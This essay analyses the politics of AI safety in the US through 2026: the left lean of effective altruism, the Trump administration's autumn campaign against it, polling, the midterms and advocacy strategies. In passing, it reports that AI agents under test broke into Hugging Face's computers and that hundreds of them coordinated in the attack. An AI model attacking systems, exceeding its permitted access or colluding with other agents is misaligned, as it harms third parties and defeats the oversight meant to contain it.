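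AE Studio was too hopeful about Trump himself. In 2024 it thought he was probably sympathetic to the basic concern, because he had described "super duper AI" as frightening. It also warned that he and his allies were unpredictable. By September 2026 he was calling the danger a hoax.

One reader who supported AE Studio's outreach thought some proposals for international agreements fail for a different reason. They sound naive to people in Washington, in both parties, because they seem to assume that governments would cooperate for the good of the world. The reader recommended arguing from American interests and recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. If the reader is right, some safety advocates need to learn more about foreign policy, and having more Republican contacts would help only indirectly.

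Geoffrey Miller, who had complained about effective altruism's double standard on diversity, approached conservatives as a fellow conservative. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which drew about 1,200 people, including senators and many of the administration's staff. He argued that superintelligent AI would be disastrous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the talk on the last four because he had found that many people are strangely unconcerned about extinction.

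Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He warned that AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the Bay Area, and he called for an immediate worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. He answered the objection that China would build it first by arguing that the two countries were racing towards the same cliff, so each would gain by stopping.

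He judged the talk fairly successful. He got good questions and follow-up interest from conservative media, including an interview for Bannon's programme, but it is unknown whether he changed any official's mind. He also argued for caution by presenting AI developers as liberal atheists, and rationalists as members of a cult that hopes for salvation from a machine. A year later, the Trump administration used a similar description of the people around AI to argue against caution.

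### The campaign of autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. KBIA reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development.

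The attack on effective altruism seems to have started among ordinary users of X. DataRepublican, a pseudonymous right-wing account, describes in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* how prominent Democrats, technology executives and AI safety advocates quickly shared Coxon's post. Right-wing users then suspected an organised campaign and began to trace the funding of groups such as METR, and they kept coming across the words "effective altruism".

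Within a week the administration had joined in. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared effective altruism to Marxism-Leninism.

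By 24 September a memo against effective altruism was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) published extracts in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* and reported that the memo's writer was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The memo was therefore campaign material, not a statement of government policy.

The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families", hypothetical future people before the living and possible machine minds before Americans. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, and calls the Amodei family's links to the movement "The Anthropic knot". Curi and Caputo point out that the memo doesn't directly connect Amodei to most of the views it lists.

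The line about shrimp caricatures the movement's wide moral circle, which is also one of the likelier reasons so few conservatives join. Even a politically balanced movement with these values would have been open to the same attack, but it might have had more members who could see it coming.

Officials' comments about Anthropic's staff are better evidence that composition mattered. Curi and Caputo report that the White House and its allies think the company employs too many "Biden-era liberals, Democrats and strange Californians". Months before the campaign, some of Anthropic's team asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. A senior official said the White House had advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

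That would be a concrete setback, since few things help a company's case in Washington more than a meeting with the president. But "weird" doesn't have to mean liberal, and Anthropic denies belonging to the movement. It had also refused to let the military use its models for some purposes. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complaining of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the armed forces into submission. Curi and Caputo add that some officials had previously set aside their complaints about Anthropic.

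Forlini calls effective altruism "a textbook political target for Trump" and points to its left-leaning membership. The sudden demand for slower AI development can explain why the campaign began in mid-September, but the membership's politics can't, because the movement had leaned left for as long as anyone had measured it. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Congressional elections were also less than two months away.

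The different treatment of company leaders is close to a controlled comparison. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also called for slower development that month, yet Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that his politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil. He had also written the essay that set out the proposal and had fought with the administration all year, so he might have been the main target whatever his politics. I can't confidently name a single cause, but political composition probably affected whom the administration attacked, and in what words, more than it affected whether the administration opposed a slowdown.

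The effective altruism movement leans left, but this did little to protect it from criticism from the left. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-wing New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

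### How effective altruists replied

Leaders of effective altruist organizations mostly responded by explaining the movement. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" that people can sincerely misinterpret them, and he treated the attention as a chance to open up. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, liked that the movement has no leader or spokesperson but conceded that, as a result, "sometimes the story doesn't get told." Neither is quoted on the shortage of conservatives.

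The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, was more combative. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he recalls that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire, and asks how a government that created a Department of Government Efficiency can be against effectiveness. He thinks the movement's concern about AI provoked the attacks, which fits the timing. His second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026), begins with Trump's very low approval rating and then turns to the lives that the movement's donations should save. Readers who already dislike Trump will probably enjoy this, but a Republican worried about AI might conclude that the movement belongs to the other side.

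Anthropic's leaders distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother Dario has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member. These denials were unlikely to convince the company's critics, because Anthropic has many personal and financial ties to the movement.

An editorial in The Economist, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, argued that critics who want to accelerate AI find it easier to attack effective altruists than their arguments. It also granted that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions and that their moral calculations play down duties to family. Many conservatives would regard the point about family as a substantive objection that better publicity wouldn't answer.

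### What partisan investigations alleged

Some writers on the right alleged a plot. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claims that effective altruists exploited three events to win support for a slowdown: the Hugging Face attack, an open letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees, and Coxon's resignation. Most of its evidence is links between people, such as shared funders, past jobs, marriages and EA Forum accounts.

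Some of these links are real. METR did begin inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, for instance, and Coefficient Giving has funded many of the groups named. But several claims are wrong or misleading:

- The article describes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the founder and current leader of the Future of Life Institute. He was one of several co-founders and doesn't run it.
- It claims that over 1,200 AI agents colluded to escape from their test. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.
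- It lists Anthropic among the largest contributors to two members of Congress. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates' campaigns, so rankings like this normally add up donations from employees and from the company's political action committee.
- It calls Jason Crawford an effective altruist. He is better known as a leader of the "progress" movement and has written about its disagreements with effective altruism.

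The article's best evidence of planning is the timing of Coxon's announcement. It reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his post, and that his account was less than a week old and had no followers. If so, he had clearly arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but that doesn't mean Amodei, METR or any member of Congress took part. A network of charities also couldn't have planned the whole sequence, because it began when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

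DataRepublican makes a more philosophical mistake, claiming that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction isn't zero, because any chance multiplied by so large a loss outweighs everything else. Some longtermists do reason with very small probabilities, but many people who worry about AI think the danger is large. Miller puts the chance of doom well above 50%, and objecting to a risk that large doesn't require unusual ethics. DataRepublican also suggests that conservatives might agree with effective altruists on banning research that makes viruses more dangerous, even if the research would probably prevent an epidemic.

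Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* attributes the movement's Democratic voting partly to Singer's views on abortion and infanticide. It offers no evidence for this, and members' youth, education and lack of religion are more likely explanations.

These articles are poor evidence about effective altruists, but they show what a Republican aide may find when looking up the movement. Dossier and DataRepublican both object to its secular outlook, and Dossier also objects to how its members vote. The Stanford Review focuses mainly on money and personal connections. A more politically mixed movement would have been less exposed to complaints about its outlook and voting, but about as exposed to complaints about its money and connections.

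### Political committees and bills in Congress

Donors who care about AI safety have also spent money on elections. In 2022 Protect Our Future, a committee that Bankman-Fried funded, spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran in the Democratic primary for an Oregon congressional seat and lost. Flynn's campaign was mainly about preventing pandemics, but it gave people in politics an early impression of effective altruists as rich outsiders working within the Democratic Party.

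The newer committees take more care to be bipartisan. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, lead Public First, which supports AI regulation and has a separate affiliated committee for each party. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026, and The Stanford Review describes the company as its main funder.

Opponents of AI regulation have organised in much the same way. KBIA reports that Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who want to regulate it. The group started with more than $100 million and also works with both parties.

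Funding candidates from both parties may weaken the charge that AI safety is a Democratic cause, but it doesn't address Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants to write the rules for its own industry. The size of Anthropic's donation probably makes that claim more believable.

Bills on advanced AI have come from both parties too. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, jointly proposed that the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems. On 23 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack became public, two California congressmen introduced separate bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, cited the attack in support of his AI Kill Switch Act, while Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. The two had led the House task force on AI together in 2024. Their bills show that a Republican could take up the subject without obvious embarrassment,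 though not that many other Republicans would vote for strict rules.

After Coxon's resignation, more lawmakers wanted to talk about the risk. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to struggle to get their attention. In September he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came with urgent questions. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the lawmakers rushing to catch up were "especially but not exclusively Democrats". Perhaps Democrats trusted the messengers more. They also had much less to lose by disagreeing with Trump.

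The populist right was willing to work with people much further left than most effective altruists. In September Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both argued for strict limits on AI at a conference in Washington. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, but he also wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. Members of such an alliance can agree on restraining American companies while disagreeing about China, and recruiting more conservatives into AI safety research wouldn't remove that disagreement.

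### What selected cases can show about cause

Most of these cases became known because something dramatic happened. The press doesn't report it when a Republican aide ignores an email from a safety group or quietly helps the group. Counting the successes and failures above therefore can't show how much the shortage of conservatives has harmed the field.

Sunak's institute is enough to disprove the claim that a left-leaning field can't work with a conservative government, and Newsom's veto the claim that it can always rely on Democrats. But these cases don't show how often such things happen, or whether a more politically mixed field would have done better.

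Something other than the movement's politics must have set off the campaign of September 2026, but the campaign might not have happened without them. If effective altruism had included a few dozen prominent Republicans, some of them might have talked the administration out of attacking it, or the slogan might never have seemed worth posting.

Opponents' public statements are weaker evidence of their motives than they seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials would mock effective altruists' values 90% of the time if those values had caused their opposition. They might still do so 70% of the time if the real cause were the stock market or China, because mockery is easy and popular with their supporters. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of the first from 50% to only about 56% after hearing the mockery. Private decisions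 are more informative, so the advice against a meeting with Amodei deserves more weight than the Pentagon's slogan, even though the advice comes from one unnamed official.

Christiano met more resistance under American Democrats than under British Conservatives, the opposite of what a simple partisan explanation would predict. But the comparison leaves other explanations open because his roles differed. He was only an adviser in London, while in Washington he was joining an agency whose scientists had their own ideas about how to measure risk.

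A better study would start from a complete list of cases instead of the famous ones. Researchers could collect every AI bill in the fifty state legislatures over several years and record what it would do, which groups supported it and how each party voted. They could then compare Republican support for similar bills with and without the backing of groups linked to effective altruism. These groups may avoid bills that Republicans are sure to reject, so a simple comparison could hide any loss of Republican votes caused by their support. The most useful bills would be those that a group endorsed between a committee vote and a final vote, because researchers could check whether the same Republican legislators changed their votes after the endorsement.

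## Polls, message experiments and the strategies built on them

Most Americans have never heard of effective altruism, so the Trump administration's campaign against it is a poor guide to what Republican voters think about AI. In polls from autumn 2026, narrow majorities of Republicans and larger majorities of Democrats thought that AI was developing too fast and that the government was doing too little to regulate it. Most strategies for making AI safety less partisan assume that voters can continue to agree across party lines even if party leaders disagree, but the strategies differ over who could persuade Republicans.

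### What each party's voters think

Two of the autumn polls used panels recruited by random sampling, which makes them more trustworthy than polls of online volunteers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a polling centre, conducted from 24 to 28 September. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll of 2,545 adults that Ipsos conducted from 9 to 13 October for ABC and The Washington Post. The table also includes two questions from a poll of voters that Fox News (2026) conducted in mid-May.

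| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly in the US | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide things without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 68% | 55% | 13 |
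| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Oppose a new data centre in their own community | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 81% | 58% | 23 |
| Protecting the public interest should be the priority | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | Fox News | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |

Voters are less divided over AI than their leaders. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, although Trump calls the danger a hoax. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competing with China, and less to the environment. A proposal to test dangerous models therefore starts with broad support, but most Republicans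 oppose a treaty.

Differences in worry about extinction can explain only a small part of why AI safety has so few conservatives. If the field recruited evenly from everyone who thinks the risk of extinction is high, and the two parties were the same size, it would have five Democrats for every three Republicans. Among the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, progressives outnumbered conservatives by about seventeen to one.

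Many Republicans seem to support Trump's handling of AI without sharing his view of regulation. In further results from the October poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. About six in ten Republicans were MAGA supporters, so roughly 68% of the party approved. Since 54% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, at least a fifth must have held both opinions.

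The same division appeared in a May poll that asked Trump's voters to choose between safety and speed. According to *Poll* (2026), a press report on Republican disagreements about AI, 54% of his non-MAGA voters preferred safe and well-regulated AI even if China developed it faster. His MAGA voters split 42% to 42%. The poll preceded Trump's autumn campaign, so repeating the question would be a good test of how far his supporters have followed him.

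Neither party has persuaded many voters that it can handle AI, although the results depend heavily on how pollsters ask. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led 42% to 40% in a September New York Times/Siena poll, which is within the margin of error. AP-NORC found 23% for the Democrats and 21% for the Republicans, with 39% trusting neither. In the October poll, the Democrats led 26% to 19%, and 49% trusted neither. The New York Times figures leave at most 18% for all other answers combined, so that poll probably pushed undecided people towards a party. Both parties could still win over many voters.

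### The November midterms

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections decisively after many of them campaigned against data centres and large technology companies. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. AI did not necessarily decide the result. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement.

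Republican voters mostly put party ahead of their views on data centres. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most self-identified Republicans opposed having one in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), which reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults, gives somewhat more support to the idea that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic traits. But some of them may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

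The local votes on data centres were much more lopsided. The Center for AI Safety counts 44 restrictive results out of 45, while the survey researchers count 40 out of 41. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The institute favours light regulation, but its objection is fair. Voters who want to protect their water supply and electricity bills may have no opinion about whether an AI system could escape human control.

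The election results of the rival political committees are also poor evidence of what voters think. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, the pro-regulation group that Anthropic helps to fund, won their elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several of Public First's Republicans lost while its Democrats did better. Republicans generally did badly that year, so these losses don't show that Republican voters punish candidates who support AI safety.

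Some candidates backed by the industry still disagreed with it on regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, and he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

The election probably changed how politicians act more than it showed what voters think. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that some Democrats now claim a mandate to investigate technology companies, and that Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would print. If Democrats make AI regulation one of their main causes, Republicans who wanted it for their own reasons may start to see it as the other party's project.

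### How party cues and messengers change opinions

A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands on an issue. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) used Trump's habit of taking both sides to test how much such cues matter. The study asked Americans about several policies and told some of them, at random, that Trump supported either the liberal version or the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position they had heard he held. Trump could therefore probably persuade his supporters either to support AI regulation or to oppose it.

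Arguments can still persuade people when their party's leader disagrees. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand gave 4,531 Americans arguments about 24 policy issues, sometimes alongside the contrary position of Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's position often changed people's views more than the argument did. But the argument was about as persuasive when people also saw the leader's position, so the two effects seem to add up. A Republican who hears a good case for testing AI models can therefore become more favourable to testing but still oppose it because Trump does.

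Some Republicans have also changed their minds about climate change after hearing about it from people on their own side. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a month-long campaign of online video advertisements in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a former Republican congressman, a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. In surveys of 1,600 people, the campaign produced an increase of several percentage points in Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans.

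The comparison group wasn't exposed to the campaign, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the messengers from the effect of what they said. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) tested the messenger more directly by attributing corrections of false claims about climate science to different partisan sources. Corrections attributed to Republicans were the most persuasive. People may find a Republican who accepts the scientific consensus more credible than a Democrat who does, because the Republican is speaking against the party's usual interests.

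Whether people accept a claim can depend on the proposed solution as well as the speaker. In a small experiment for *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay gave Republicans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, paired with different remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% accepted the statement, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. This difference is much larger than the effect of the advertising campaign, though a one-off response in a small study is easier to change than the opinions of a whole district. AE Studio changed both the messenger and the remedy in its meetings with Republicans, and these experiments suggest that the remedy could account for a good part of its success.

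Fewer experiments deal with AI policy itself. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Stories about AI engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did. But the experiment wasn't designed to compare Republican and Democratic messengers, and legislators who open a link won't necessarily vote for a bill.

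There seems to be no large published experiment in which Republicans hear the same case about AI catastrophe from a Republican, a Democrat and a researcher with no stated party. One would be fairly cheap to run. If half of Republicans normally supported a proposal, researchers would need about 1,560 in each group, or roughly 4,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise. They should also vary the proposal, comparing, for example, a domestic testing law with an international treaty.

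Public opinion may already be responding to Trump's cue. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans viewed AI more favourably than the country as a whole. But a shift of that size could partly be sampling noise, and people had also been hearing good news about AI.

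### What happened to climate change

People who worry that AI safety will become a Democratic cause often point to climate change, which wasn't always partisan. George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In Gallup's 1997 poll, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. The party gaps on AI in the autumn polls, mostly between 13 and 30 points, are already much wider than the climate gap was in 1997, though the questions are too different for an exact comparison.

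Several things drove the parties apart on climate change. Emissions limits threatened oil, coal and car companies, and a group of them campaigned against such limits throughout the 1990s. The proposed remedies involved taxes, regulation and international agreements, which many conservatives already disliked. Al Gore became the best-known advocate of action, so the issue became associated with Democrats.

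Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democrats' advocacy helped cause the Republican reaction on climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that statements by party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in climate scepticism among Republicans. A survey experiment with about 3,000 people provided further evidence that such statements affected Republicans' views. Republicans apparently formed their opinions partly in reaction to the Democrats' position. AI safety could face a similar reaction after the midterms, because the politicians now speaking most loudly about AI are Democrats.

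Scientists' own politics were probably not the main cause of the partisan split over warming. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American scientists in 2009, 55% were Democrats and 6% were Republicans, but scientists presumably also leaned Democratic in 1997, when voters in the two parties still agreed about warming. Atmospheric scientists also raised the alarm about the ozone layer, yet Ronald Reagan's administration signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Substitutes for the chemicals were within reach, and the largest manufacturer came to support international limits.

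Scientists can lose conservatives' trust by taking sides openly. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, later ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who were told trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. The endorsement had little effect on what people thought of either candidate.

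Scientists seem to risk less credibility by advocating a policy than by endorsing a candidate. In *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, not when he called for action on climate change. So AI researchers can probably ask for safety laws without losing much trust, provided they don't also campaign for a party.

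The analogy has limits. Oil companies mostly resisted climate policy together, whereas AI companies are funding both sides of the fight over regulation. Some prominent populist Republicans also sympathise with AI safety, and many of the risks of AI, such as job losses and harm to children, are closer to people's lives than rising temperatures seemed in the 1990s. But Trump has already attacked AI safety much more directly than any Republican president attacked climate science in its first years as a public issue.

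### Recruiting conservatives or funding their own organisations

AE Studio and others want existing groups to bring in more conservatives, who could explain AI's risks to Republicans as insiders and notice when a proposal would offend Republicans. The messenger experiments support this strategy only for recruits who already have standing among conservatives, since the speakers in the climate advertisements had spent decades in politics, the military or evangelical churches. A young conservative who joins a Berkeley non-profit has no such standing, and critics of effective altruism could easily treat her as a convert to the movement.

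Hiring people for their politics could also mean passing over better-qualified applicants, and in Washington, D.C., where many policy groups are based, the law forbids employers to discriminate by political affiliation. Groups could legally recruit more widely, as some fellowships now do, but the results would come slowly.

The alternative is to support separate organisations led by conservatives. Supporters think Republicans will trust a group that shares their general outlook, and that a left-leaning field can't produce such a group by hiring a few people. The Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group that works on AI, already makes its case in terms of children, work and community. The climate experiments fit this strategy best, because such leaders would have an obvious place in the Republican coalition before they spoke about AI.

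Its main drawback is a loss of control, because such a group might settle for laws that matter to its own supporters but do little to prevent extinction. If the field's usual donors funded the group, journalists on the right would probably find the connection and call it a front, so its first large donors should ideally be conservatives.

In *The Flood*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht makes a broader case for new organisations. He expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and to spend part of the money on politics. But Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and he thinks they mostly use the same tactics. Donors who dislike those tactics have no other groups to fund, and politicians who care about safety but disagree with the groups' other positions may avoid the subject.

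Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would enact a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI and strengthen the government's own AI testing centre. In exchange, it would override many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that hardly mentioned the draft's safety provisions.

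Leicht thinks the groups bet that waiting would bring a better deal, and also bet on an alliance with unions, child-safety groups and populists who would never trade state laws for narrow rules on the most advanced models. He calls both choices reasonable but wants other organisations to make different bets. He also admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway.

The midterms strengthen his opponents' case on the first point, since a Democratic House may offer stronger terms. But any law will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, which supports Leicht on the second point. Under his plan, however, if several safety groups ask for different things, a politician can endorse the weakest proposal and claim the field's approval. Leicht also warns that money that flows too narrowly and visibly will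 provoke opponents, and a rush of new groups with the same wealthy donors could do that.

### Keeping to one cause

Another strategy is to keep AI safety separate from any cause it doesn't need. Its supporters think well-known researchers should stop commenting publicly on housing, abortion or the Middle East. They argue that someone who believes AI could kill everyone shouldn't give half the country an unrelated reason to stop listening. They accept that the field can't avoid politics entirely, because computing power, legal liability and treaties are political subjects.

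The experiment with Nature's endorsement is good evidence for this strategy, which also takes few resources and doesn't depend on finding any conservatives. But individuals would have to keep quiet about things they care about, and an organisation that tried to enforce the rule on its staff's private accounts would probably cause resentment. Silence also can't hide the political donations of the field's largest funder, or make a treaty more appealing to Republicans who want the United States to act alone.

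Refusing to discuss anything except extinction may also lose the field allies. Unions, churches and parents' groups will want to know whether AI safety researchers care about the harms that brought these groups into the debate, and researchers who won't discuss those harms will find it hard to answer.

### A mass movement, or an alliance with the left

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for the opposite approach, a broad coalition built around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with signs that few outsiders would have understood. In an earlier survey of 17 AI safety experts, their main complaints were that the field's arguments were too theoretical and that it was "too insular". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group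 Humans First told Transformer that Congress will eventually act on AI, and that the constituencies that organise will shape what it does.

The polls suggest that a coalition could attract more supporters. In the October poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction, and majorities of both parties were worried about jobs. Transformer also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, said that advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination".

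Leicht objects that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns may drop extinction. He also told Transformer that what rallies a crowd doesn't always make good policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among those concerns, so it may need a coalition to get any attention.

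The midterms partly support both of them. Opponents of data centres won almost everywhere people voted on the issue, which shows that an AI issue can move large numbers of voters. But the Center for AI Safety notes that companies blocked in one state will build in another, and that engineers can improve models without new data centres. The coalition's most successful demand so far would therefore do little to prevent a catastrophe.

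A mass movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips circulated of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the remarks.

Some people would rather focus on the left, where recruiting is easiest. They argue that most members of the two communities are already left of centre, that large majorities of Democratic voters want regulation, and that the left's distrust of big companies would have made safety researchers warier of working for AI developers. They can also cite the Center for AI Safety, which says that the newly elected members of Congress who favour measures as strong as a pause tend to be progressives, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan.

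In the short run, the midterm results favour this strategy more than any other, but the climate evidence also counts most heavily against it. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that making Democrats the public face of AI safety would push Republicans away, including some who now want stronger rules. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He has an interest in discouraging the other side, but he is right about the threshold for most bills. Some people on the left would also be reluctant partners, because they think the industry exaggerates what AI can do and see talk of extinction as part of the sales pitch.

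Leaning left hinders AI safety advocates least in state legislation, since Democrats can pass laws in the states they control. It hinders them most when they seek a treaty, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve one and most Republicans in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to act independently on AI.

### Leaving composition alone

The last strategy is to stop worrying about the field's political makeup. Its supporters would hire the best researchers whatever their politics, let professional lobbyists deal with each party, and change proposals that fail for reasons unrelated to the people behind them. They can point out that scientists were overwhelmingly Democratic during both the ozone agreement and the climate fight, while the cost of the remedy and the position of industry differed much more between the two. Campbell and Kay's experiment also supports them, since it changed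 Republicans' answers without changing the scientists.

This approach costs almost nothing and suits technical research well, but it is riskier for groups that write policy. Hired lobbyists can say which senator might support a bill, but they usually arrive after the researchers have chosen what to propose. A team without conservatives may not realise until then that most Republicans dislike its chosen remedy. If AI safety becomes a mainly Democratic cause in the next few years, the Republicans who could have argued for it will have more to lose by doing so. Bob Inglis, the former congressman in the climate advertisements, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.
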